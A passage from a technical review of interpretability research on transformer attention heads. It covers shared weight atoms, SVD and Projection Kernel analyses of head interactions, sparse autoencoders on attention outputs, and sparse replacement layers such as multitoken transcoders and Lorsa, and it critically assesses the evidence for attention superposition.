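The key, value and output matrices have their own sets of atoms. With one atom for every three layers, the attention weights shrink by two thirds. The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch, learning the atoms and coefficients along with everything else:

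| Model size | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, MASA | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, MASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million parameters | 33.5% | 33.7% | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| 335 million | 37.3% | 37.4% | 44.5 | 45.0 |
| 729 million | 42.1% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 31.3 |

The small models do as well with shared atoms as without them, while the largest does slightly worse. These results show that a model can learn to work with shared components, but they can't show that ordinary transformers have them, because MASA builds the sharing in.

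Zhussip and colleagues also compressed existing models trained in the ordinary way, which provides some evidence about what such models contain. Cutting the attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B by 20% reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 70.1%. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, a 30% cut reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 52.0%. These results also relied on grouping similar neighboring layers and adding a separate correction for each layer. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce much less sharing between layers than MASA's models can tolerate.

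The order of heads may contribute to this difference. An atom has a fixed block for each head position, so MASA combines the third head of one layer with the third head of another. In an ordinary model, heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so two layers could contain similar heads in a different order, and MASA would not capture the similarity.

The atoms are also not unique. Zhussip and colleagues call their method dictionary learning, but they don't require sparse coefficients when training from scratch. Mixtures of the atoms would therefore work equally well, so it would be a mistake to interpret a single atom as a mechanism.

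### Singular vectors as channels between heads

Researchers can also ask how heads in different layers communicate. An earlier head influences a later one if it writes in directions that the later head reads. Elhage and colleagues measured this with a *composition score*, which multiplies the two heads' matrices and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the originals:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\|W'\,W_{OV}^h\|}{\|W'\|\,\|W_{OV}^h\|}$$

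Here $W'$ is the later head's QK or OV circuit, transposed if the question is what its queries read.

The score worked in small models, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Talking Heads*, 2024) found it too noisy in GPT-2 Small, where pairs of heads known to interact in the IOI circuit didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The researchers then used SVD to split each OV circuit into 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. Scoring the components separately made the signal much clearer. For example, one component of S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the head's average with name mover 9.9.

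Interventions support this interpretation of the weights. Merullo and colleagues measured how much more the name mover attends to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the top-scoring component from one S-inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14%. Keeping only the top-scoring component in each of these heads reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The largest parts of a head's weights can therefore be irrelevant to a behavior, and compression methods that discard the smallest parts first may remove parts the behavior depends on.

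The components carry a signal about position. Scaling one of them up or down made the name mover avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were. Replacing these signals with those from a minimally different prompt reduced the model's margin between the names by 97.5%, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases.

Three such components from two S-inhibition heads also help with longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a list of objects, repeated all but one, and asked for the missing one. Setting the three components to suitable values raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. They chose these values using the position of the correct answer, so the experiment shows that the channel can steer the model, but not that it contains unused information about the answer. The result is still some of the best evidence in this literature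 that directions found in the weights of several heads work together as a unit.

The method recovered much of the IOI circuit from weights alone, but only by starting from a component already known to matter. It also found no standout component for the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads, probably because this connection carries the identity of a token, which requires many directions, while a choice between two positions requires only one.

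### When singular vectors match features

Such components may not match the features of a real model. Singular vectors have to be orthogonal, so SVD could mix up the features, as it did the motifs in the three-head example.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, combine the weights with actual inputs. They apply SVD to a head's QK circuit, which turns each attention score into a sum of 64 terms:

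$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

This has the same form as collaborative attention, except that each head has its own pairs of directions and the directions must be orthogonal. For each pair of tokens, the researchers set aside as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. A previous-token head mostly used one term, while a duplicate-token head used many, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens.

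They then traced which earlier heads had written along the remaining directions. After they filtered the trace to its most frequent connections, 52% of its heads belonged to the published IOI circuit, and it included 69% of that circuit's heads. Removing the signal from a connection usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it made the model better, even though these edits changed the residual stream's length by less than 1%.

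The small number of terms is weaker evidence than the interventions. Negative terms cancel many of the positive ones by construction, so the rule would leave few terms even for some random numbers. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) later added the missing control. In Pythia-160M, scores became concentrated in a few terms during training, but not when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values. The concentration therefore depends on the SVD directions, not just on a few large singular values.

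Franco and colleagues also studied when singular vectors should match features. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while one head learned to attend whenever a certain feature was present in the current token and another in an earlier one. The head's top singular vectors lined up with these two features. They proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions and only one pair matters to the head. If the features are spread less evenly but don't overlap too much, the match is approximate.

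The case of several pairs is more surprising, since the features themselves have to become orthogonal. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs that mattered to the head, training made the relevant features orthogonal as well as adjusting the head. This answers the objection from the three-head example, where the motifs were fixed.

However, the researchers gave each of the 20 pairs a different target strength. SVD has a unique answer only when the singular values differ, so it could have returned any mixture of pairs that had equal strengths. When the head had more relevant features than dimensions, the least important ones began to share singular vectors. Real models may also have directions that are common to many features, and a singular vector could line up with one of those instead of a single feature. These results concern a single head, and Franco and colleagues leave open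 how several heads divide up features.

### ICA on successor heads

ICA does not require the original directions to be orthogonal. In September 2024, Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson of Anthropic applied it to the OV circuits of *successor heads* in an informal note, "Investigating successor heads". A successor head promotes the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Some of these heads also have other functions, so each head's weights are a natural place to look for several components.

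OV circuits can suit ICA well. A researcher can apply the circuit to every token in the vocabulary and treat the tokens as samples. A component for weekdays would be near zero for almost all tokens and large for a few, the strongly non-Gaussian shape that ICA looks for. ICA then assumes independence across the vocabulary rather than across running text, so two behaviors that always occur together in sentences could still be separable if they involve different tokens. The disadvantage is that very rare tokens count as much as common ones. To find components shared between heads, the researcher would also have to put several heads' OV circuits in the same table.

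Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The note is a precedent for using ICA on weights, but it can't establish whether the components are units that the model uses.

### Measuring the overlap between whole heads

Splitting heads into single directions works poorly when a connection uses many of them. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare whole subspaces instead. In GPT-2 Small, each of a head's four weight matrices picks out a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The Projection Kernel finds the closest pair of directions in two such subspaces, then the closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. It adds up the squared cosines of the 64 angles:

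$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The result is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. If the subspaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise at right angles, it equals the number of shared directions. Unlike the composition score, it does not depend on how strongly a head uses each direction.

The measure shows strong overlap between what previous-token heads write and what the keys of induction heads read, both in a two-layer model and in GPT-2 Small. Merullo and colleagues had found no standout component for this connection. The two results are compatible if the signal is spread over many directions that each contribute a little.

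Yamagiwa and colleagues also ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small to test whether heads with known roles would rank highest. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because 36 of the 144 heads had known roles. The Projection Kernel did moderately better than this, averaging 0.395, and the composition score did barely better, averaging 0.265. For connections between outputs and values, three other similarity measures did better than both.

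High overlap doesn't always mean a specific connection. Head 4.7 overlapped with an unusually large number of earlier and later heads, but it attends mainly to the current token, so it may just pass on information that the residual stream would carry forward anyway. Yamagiwa and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish this from a specific connection. Their measure also missed some known connections, such as those from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of S-inhibition heads.

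Yamagiwa and colleagues compare the observed overlaps with those of random subspaces, which is a useful but weak null control. For GPT-2 Small, their formula predicts an average overlap of 5.33 with a standard deviation of only 0.11. Even the type of pairing most similar to this baseline had a noticeably different spread, so almost any trained heads might look significantly related. The researchers recommend caution with such tests and suggest a baseline built from the observed weights. The Projection Kernel also compares heads only in pairs, so finding components shared by many heads would require a further step, such as clustering.

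### Connections that text rarely uses

A more basic problem for all methods that use only weights is that some weights are *interference weights*, by-products of storing more features than there are dimensions. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees to each other. A head that reads the first feature with weight 1 must also read each of the others with weight −0.5, although only the first connection is useful.

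Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this in small networks without attention. One network had to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but the trained network also had many connections between different features, called interference weights. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing independently trained models could therefore help identify interference in attention heads, although the heads would first have to be matched between the models.

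In this network the useful weights were also larger, so a threshold would have removed most of the interference. This didn't work when the researchers gave a network a more complicated function to compute, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, because the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues saw a similar overlap in an earlier study of a small language model and regard it as a central reason why the problem is hard. They describe their results as very preliminary.

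In one of their experiments, they divided the features into two sets that never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. Interference between features that never occur together does no harm, so training puts no pressure on the model to reduce it. This is especially relevant to factoring heads because the largest weights in a model can be ones that are never used on any text.

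This affects each weight-based method differently. The factorizations in *TensorLLM* and collaborative attention minimize the squared error in the weights, so they use most of their capacity to fit large weights, whether or not these matter. The Projection Kernel counts all of a head's directions equally, including directions that are hardly used in text. Singular vectors are less affected when a researcher checks which ones real inputs activate, as Franco and Crovella do, but their method then no longer relies on weights alone.

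Weights can also combine operations that are separate in the model's computation. Olah and colleagues give the example of two features stored as opposite directions along one dimension. If the network has to double both features, a single weight does this. A factorization would correctly find one part in the weights, even though the network uses it for two operations.

A more principled way to identify interference is to remove a connection and see whether the model's predictions get worse, an idea related to methods that decompose parameters by their effect on the output. Testing every connection between features this way is impractical in a large model, since 10 million features would have 100 trillion connections. Olah and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect on its target. Most of these substitutes have to be measured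 on data, so the results again depend on the choice of text, which weight-based methods were meant to avoid.

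## Dictionaries trained on what attention layers output

Researchers can avoid connections that text rarely uses by running the model on text and decomposing what its attention layers produce. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For a vector $z$, it computes an activation $f_i$ for each dictionary entry, or *feature*, and a reconstruction $\hat z$:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot z + c_i), \qquad \hat z = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

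The vector $w_i$ detects feature $i$, and $d_i$, which has length 1, is the direction the feature adds. Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimize, on average over many tokens,

$$\|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes feature activations, so most features are zero on any given token. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

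### Dividing a feature among heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to whole attention layers. Because the heads' contributions can't be told apart once they are summed in the layer's output, they took each head's average of its value vectors, before the output matrix, and concatenated these averages. In GPT-2 Small, 12 heads with 64 numbers each give a 768-dimensional vector.

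Every feature direction then consists of one block per head, $d_i^h$, and the lengths of the blocks give the head loadings:

$$\ell_{hi} = \frac{\|d_i^h\|}{\sum_{g} \|d_i^g\|}$$

A feature that uses only one head has a loading of 1 on that head. Because $w_i$ splits into blocks in the same way, researchers can also break down a feature's activation at a particular token $t$:

$$f_i(t) = c_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le t} A^h_{tj}\; w_i^h \cdot W_V^h x_j \quad \text{whenever this sum is positive}$$

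Each term is head $h$'s contribution from source token $j$. Summing the terms for one head gives the attribution by head, and summing those for one source token gives the attribution by source. Unlike the loadings, these contributions can be negative, so they can reveal heads that oppose each other.

The heads' contributions to an output feature also change from text to text, so the feature has no fixed assignment to heads, as Jermyn and colleagues point out. Their multitoken transcoders learn a fixed assignment instead.

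### Features in three models

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on three models:

| Model | Layers | Features in each SAE | Active at once, on average | Loss recovered | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L (two layers) | The second | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | All 12 | 24,576 or 49,152 | 3–21 | 76–99% | 60–97% |
| Gemma-2B | One middle layer | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

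"Loss recovered" measures how well the model predicts when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real vectors, on a scale where a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and replacing the vectors with zeros scores 0%. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeros may be too harsh a baseline, which would make the scores look better. For the last column, two of the researchers rated 30 features per layer, after excluding features that never activated. Because the sample is so small, the 60% for one GPT-2 layer has a confidence interval from 41% to 77%.

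Three families of features recurred across the models. Induction features predict that a particular token will repeat, local context features are active within a stretch of text, such as a question, and high-level context features are active throughout a text on some topic, such as pets. GPT-2 Small also had features for names, for the next item in a sequence, and for suppressing a word that had already appeared.

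One induction feature in the two-layer model activates on the second "black" in a text that already contained "blackboard". A single induction head accounts for 94% of the variance in its activation. Removing the feature increased loss, and 82% of that increase was on tokens where "board" was the right prediction.

They then selected 586 features with a loading of at least 0.6 on this head. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction, compared with only 3 of 500 features with loadings below 0.1. The loadings therefore pick out features with a common function. The number of features is a much weaker guide to how many operations the head performs, because one head that can copy any token will appear as a separate feature for each token, as in the sparse replacement layers of He and colleagues.

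### A feature that three heads compute

The most relevant example for shared components is a feature in the two-layer model that activates on questions beginning with "Which" and promotes a question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in its activation. The token "Which" provides most of their contribution and explains over 95% of the variance when the feature is strongly active.

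He and colleagues cite features that draw on several heads as evidence for attention superposition. The "Which" feature is clear evidence that information about the question is distributed across heads, but not that the layer has more behaviors than heads, or even that the three heads it draws on form a unit. In some texts with two occurrences of "Which", for example, one of these heads attends mainly to the later occurrence, while another attends about equally to both.

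The SAE's training objective also favors combining heads that are active at the same time into one feature. Suppose three heads each write a vector of length 1 in every "Which" question, for unrelated reasons. Three single-head features would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of $3\lambda$. A single feature with an equal block in each head would reproduce the same vectors with an activation of $\sqrt{3}$, for a penalty of about $1.73\lambda$. Training would favor this single feature even if later layers used the three heads' outputs for different purposes.

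An intervention could help distinguish these cases. If later layers use only the combined signal, removing one head's share should have the same effect as weakening the whole feature by the same amount.

### Why one layer has two induction heads

Models often have many induction heads that seem redundant. GPT-2 Small has two in the same layer, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features with the highest loadings on each head. The features for head 5.1 were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, as when "A B" appears after an earlier "A B C". For head 5.5, one matching token was usually enough.

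The researchers then tested this idea without the SAE. On repeated random tokens, they measured how much each head attended to the token that induction would predict. After a one-token match, head 5.5 already gave that token about 0.7 of its attention, while head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3. After longer matches, head 5.1 gave it over 0.7. In ordinary text with longer matches, they replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, leaving a one-token match. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

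This is strong evidence that the two heads differ, because it does not depend on whether the SAE found the right features. But it explains only one apparent redundancy. Earlier researchers had found that both induction heads in a two-layer model responded to longer matches.

Induction heads in the IOI circuit send a signal about the position of the repeated name, but the original study did not determine what that signal was. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 whose removal noticeably reduced the model's preference for the right name. All three seemed to depend on whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and".

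To check this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the two induction layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. Changing the names and adding filler text in two places preserved 93% of the model's margin, as long as the name stayed on the same side of "and". Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. Changing it to "plus" preserved 68%, so the signal isn't tied entirely to the word "and".

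The SAEs could not cover the whole circuit. In layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, substituting the reconstructions noticeably reduced the margin. The researchers suspect that later layers have many rare features for individual names, which are harder for an SAE to learn.

### Inspecting every head in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues repeated the ten-feature inspection for all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. An annotator judged whether the features with the highest loadings on each head were related:

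| The head's top ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Anything else | 118 |

The estimate that about 90% of heads have several jobs includes 130 of the 144 heads, all but the 14 candidates for a single job. It falls to 85% if the eight heads with minor exceptions also count as having a single job. One of the 14 candidates is head 8.1, whose features all involve copying prepositions.

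The researchers used ablation to confirm that head 10.2 was one of the multi-purpose heads. Its features suggested that it copies digits and completes web addresses. On artificial texts for each task, removing this head impaired the model more than removing any other head in its layer.

Kissane and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because a head with ten related features may have other jobs that rank lower. But it is a lower bound only if one accepts the annotator's judgment of how general a job can be, and under a broader definition it could be too high. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 promote words related to the current context. The annotator classified the head as multi-purpose because some of the contexts were unrelated, but the researchers say it could equally count as a general context head.

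The ranking also favors features that one head writes almost alone. A feature divided equally among four heads has a loading of 0.25 on each, so it is unlikely to reach any head's top ten. The inspection therefore largely misses functions that several heads share, although it can show that a single head has more than one function.

### Low-dimensional outputs and dead features

A large SAE may contain many *dead features*, which never activate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, connect this problem to the geometry of attention outputs. They collected 10 million output vectors, computed the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the resulting table, and measured its *effective rank*:

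$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank of a set of vectors equals the number of dimensions if the vectors vary equally in all of them, and is lower if a few dimensions dominate. It was about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and around 90% for MLP outputs. The residual stream was usually around 90% too, but in Qwen3-8B running on code its effective rank was 2,000 out of 4,096, below the attention output's 2,410. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the loss, while MLP outputs needed 95%.

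Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest that attention outputs have a low effective rank because heads write to overlapping subspaces, which they link to attention superposition. Overlap would lower the effective rank, but so would outputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, two perpendicular directions with singular values of 9 and 1 have an effective rank of only 1.38, although they don't overlap. We therefore can't use effective rank to determine whether heads share directions.

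They also found that dead features were most common where the effective rank was lowest. These are the shares of dead features in SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features and 64 active at a time:

| Layer | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 76% | 0.06% |
| 15 | 55% | 8% |
| 23 | 57% | 0.09% |

A likely reason is that features start training in random directions, which lie partly outside the subspace where attention outputs vary, so they respond weakly. Once some features have adapted to the data, they fill the $k$ available places, and features that are never active receive no further training. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe the relationship as a strong correlation and leave the cause to future work.

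Their remedy, *Active Subspace Initialization*, projects the random starting directions onto the subspace in which the data vary most. In an SAE with 32,768 features, this reduced the number of dead features from about 16,000 to 4. Projecting onto a random subspace instead made results worse.

With a million features, the remedy reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%, but only when combined with SparseAdam, an optimizer that updates only active features. The usual optimizer builds up outdated information about inactive ones. The remedy also has little effect when training begins with many active features and gradually reduces them, because the directions drift out of the subspace in the meantime.

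In the SAE with 32,768 features, the remedy doubled the number of live features but lowered the reconstruction error by only 5%. In a blind rating of 50 features from each kind of SAE, 31 had a clear pattern with the remedy and 30 without it. The added features seem similar in quality to the others, but these tests don't show whether they correspond to new units in the model.

Wang, Ge and colleagues found that the output matrix strongly shrinks some directions, which also bears on where to train an SAE. Kissane and colleagues had expected the same features before and after the matrix, since the two vectors are related by a linear map. An SAE trained before the matrix can have its features divided among heads, but it must accurately reproduce even the directions that the matrix will shrink, so it may use features on differences that barely reach later layers.

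### One dictionary for two layers

Jermyn and colleagues trained a single SAE on the concatenated value vectors of two layers. At equal error, it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, one for each layer. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these contained the clearest induction heads. For the comparison, they added the active feature counts of the two separate SAEs, and combined their normalized errors by adding them and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$.

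The formula for combining the errors may exaggerate the difference. If normalized error means the share of variance that an SAE fails to reproduce, the comparable figure for two layers with equal variance is the average of their errors. Dividing their sum by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2 would then overstate the separate SAEs' error by 41%.

Even if the saving is accurate, repeated information could explain it. The residual stream carries information forward, so if a token's vector encodes that the token is a surname at layer 4, it may still do so at layer 10. Two separate SAEs need one feature each to represent this, while a joint SAE needs only one. If every feature in one layer had a counterpart in the other, the joint SAE would need half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined.

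Value vectors also describe what a head could copy from a token, before attention determines whether it copies anything. Heads in the two layers could send the same available information to different places for different purposes. The experiment therefore supports Jermyn and colleagues' claim of cross-layer representations, but not their broader conclusion that attention superposition extends across layers.

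One control would be to randomize the value weights in both layers and retrain the SAEs on the same residual streams. If the joint SAE still needed half as many features, the reduction would come from the residual streams rather than the learned value weights. To show that a joint feature is a single unit, one would also have to intervene on it in each layer and compare the effects.

Jermyn and colleagues also used the two-layer SAE to study the sizes of feature clusters. If induction copies information along many directions, it should appear as a large cluster of features with similar head loadings, while simpler behaviors should form small clusters. They grouped the features by their loadings and found a smooth range of cluster sizes, with no separation into large and small. Clusters of features may therefore be better candidates for units than single features, but the loadings alone don't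 show where one cluster should end.

### Why a head attended where it did

Attribution by source token treats the attention weights $A^h_{tj}$ as fixed, so it shows what a head copied from a token but not why the head attended there. It can therefore miss a token's most important effect, which may be to reduce the attention on other tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to "://", which activates a feature for the ends of web addresses. If "twitter" also appears and takes half of that attention, the contribution from "://" falls by half. The attribution for "twitter" doesn't include this reduction, only what the head copies from "twitter", which may be close to zero.

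Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found a feature of this kind in GPT-2 Small. To explain attention itself, they expressed the two tokens' vectors as sums of SAE features, which splits the attention score into a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}^h\, x_j \approx \sum_{p,q} f_p(x_t)\, f_q(x_j)\; d_p^\top W_{QK}^h\, d_q$$

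They turned the most important pairs into rules. For example, one feature is active on "then" if "If" came earlier. Other rules describe *distractors* such as "twitter", which draw attention away and suppress a feature. In the first layer, adding a distractor to the start of a text lowered the feature's activation, and more copies lowered it further. Researchers who only look at texts that strongly activate a feature will tend to miss such rules.

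About 100 pairs described most features well, though the rules were less accurate in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since it compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that didn't activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues also trained a separate SAE for each head, so their rules can't describe a feature that several heads compute together.

Kissane and colleagues applied the same expansion to the connection between S-inhibition head 8.6 and name mover 9.9 in the IOI circuit. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the part of the attention score that the researchers studied. When the prompt begins "When Mary and John", these pairs reduce attention to "John", as the name "S-inhibition" implies. When it begins "When John and Mary", they increase attention to "Mary", so the head also promotes the correct name.

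## Sparse models trained to imitate attention layers

A sparse autoencoder describes an attention layer's output, but not how the layer computed it. Some researchers therefore train a *replacement layer* of many simple heads to produce the same outputs as the original layer from the same inputs. Each simple head is a candidate for a unit that the original layer may spread across several heads.

### A wide layer with a penalty on complexity

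Jermyn and colleagues first tried the most direct version of this idea. They trained a layer with many ordinary heads to imitate one layer of a language model, and they penalized heads with complicated circuits. The penalty that met their theoretical requirements was, for each head,

$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

The *nuclear norm* $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it grows with the number of directions a circuit uses and with their strength.

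A short calculation shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. Suppose every direction has strength 1 and a layer implements $n$ unrelated skip-trigrams, each with one direction in its QK circuit and one in its OV circuit. If each skip-trigram has its own head, the total penalty is $n$. If a single head implements them all, its QK and OV norms both equal $n$, so the penalty is $n^{2\beta}$, which is higher if $\beta$ is above ½. The penalty therefore favors separate heads for unrelated behaviors.

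For an induction head that matches tokens along ten directions and copies along ten others, the penalty is $100^\beta$, or about 32 if $\beta$ is 0.75. Splitting it into ten heads that each copy along one direction would raise the total penalty to about 56, because each head would need the whole QK circuit. As long as $\beta$ is below 1, the penalty favors keeping induction in one head.

The trained layer contained heads for particular skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues mainly blame the training method, which was hard to scale to many heads and involved many design choices with no clear measure for comparing them. They still think the approach could work, but they moved on to simpler models in which each unit copies along only one direction. Those models are easier to train but have to split an operation like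 induction into many units.

### Multitoken transcoders

A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input. The *multitoken transcoder* extends this to attention. It takes the original heads' attention patterns as given and learns the rest, in three steps:

1. An encoder computes how active each feature is at every source token, $f_i(x_j) = \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x_j + c_i)$.
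2. Each feature has a *head loading vector* $m_i$, which mixes the original heads' patterns into one pattern for that feature. This pattern moves the feature's activation to later tokens.
3. A decoder adds the feature's direction $d_i$ at each destination token $t$, in proportion to the activation that arrives there.

The predicted output is therefore

$$\hat y_t = b + \sum_i d_i \sum_{j \le t} \Big(\sum_h m_{ih} A^h_{tj}\Big) f_i(x_j)$$

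Loadings can be negative. The transcoder also has an extra pattern that always attends to the current token, which it can use for computation that doesn't move information between tokens. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the encoder's activations.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attends to items that break a pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction. Many others attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, possibly to detect changes between tokens, though the researchers aren't sure.

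### Binding each feature to one head

Jermyn and colleagues tested for attention superposition by comparing these transcoders with a second version in which each feature could use only one head. The second version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition, especially since the first version mixes attention patterns in the same way as their toy model with five units in two heads.

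The mixed version had a built-in advantage because a feature bound to one head is a mixed feature with a single non-zero loading, so only the size of the gap between the two versions is informative. A factor of two to four is large, but it can be explained without superposition, or even heads that work together.

If the prediction has to be right for many different attention patterns, the transcoder must approximate what every head would copy from a token, using one common dictionary:

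$$W_{OV}^h\, x_j \approx \sum_i m_{ih}\, f_i(x_j)\, d_i$$

Suppose three heads copy surnames in the same output direction, but one attends to surnames after titles, one to surnames in lists and one to surnames in repeated text. A single mixed feature with three equal loadings can represent all three heads. The one-head version needs three features, and all three are active at every surname because the encoder runs before attention determines which head will read the token. If the researchers count active features at the encoder, where the penalty applies, the count triples even though the three heads never act together.

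The experiment is good evidence that heads in a layer overlap in what they copy, but weaker evidence that they share whole behaviors. One could test for shared behaviors by taking features with large loadings on several heads and checking whether those heads attend to each feature's source tokens from the same later tokens.

Jermyn and colleagues also asked whether where a head attends is tied to what it copies. They trained an SAE and a one-head decoder together, so the features had to suit reconstruction and could not adapt to attention. These features were much harder to interpret than ordinary transcoder features. The combined model also performed no better, and sometimes substantially worse, except when very few features were active. They concluded that where a head attends and what it copies are probably coupled. If so, factoring QK and OV circuits separately loses information about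 which content is copied under which conditions.

### Clusters without a natural size

Jermyn and colleagues also grouped features by clustering their head loading vectors with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups. Besides induction, they found clusters that seemed to track the position within a sentence, predict delimiters, or do induction in code. Features in the same cluster have nearly the same attention pattern and differ mainly in what they copy. A cluster may therefore be a single behavior that copies along many directions and that the transcoder had to split into several features.

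The cluster sizes followed a power law across many orders of magnitude in the number of clusters, with large clusters steadily rarer than small ones. As in the SAE trained on two layers' value vectors, the clusters did not separate into small and large groups. Jermyn and colleagues infer that attention behaviors form a continuum, from narrow ones that copy one direction to broad ones that copy a large part of the residual stream.

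However, the size of a cluster counts learned features rather than dimensions. Twenty features can span only two dimensions, and a dictionary tends to have more features for content that is common in its training text. Measuring how many dimensions the decoder directions in each cluster span would test the continuum more directly. Without a natural break, k-means also can't determine how many shared components a layer has, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters.

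### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Multitoken transcoders can mix the original attention patterns but can't learn new ones. *Low-Rank Sparse Attention* (Lorsa), the replacement layer developed by He and colleagues, learns its own. Each of its thousands of units reads along one direction $v_i$ and writes along one direction $o_i$:

$$z_i(t) = \sum_{j \le t} A^{g(i)}_{tj}\,(v_i \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat y_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i(t)\, o_i$$

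Here $g(i)$ is the group that unit $i$ belongs to. All units in a group share the same query and key weights and so have the same attention pattern. At each token, only the $K$ units with the largest $z_i(t)$ contribute to the output. He and colleagues trained a Lorsa layer for every layer of two models:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
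| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Units active at each token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in the original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

He and colleagues would have preferred to make the QK circuits one-dimensional too, but the fit became much worse when these circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, or when there were fewer sets of QK weights than original heads. This may mean the conditions for attending are inherently multidimensional. An induction head, for instance, has to match many different previous tokens. Sharing QK weights within each group of units keeps large QK circuits manageable, but it also makes each group resemble an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on its output.

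To check that Lorsa doesn't simply copy the original attention patterns, the researchers compared three ways of setting its QK weights:

| QK weights | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and frozen | 12.4% |

They conclude that the trained weights capture information that the original weights lack, but the difference is small. Freezing the weights forces every unit to use the attention pattern of a single original head, much like a feature in the one-head transcoder, but raises the error by only about a tenth.

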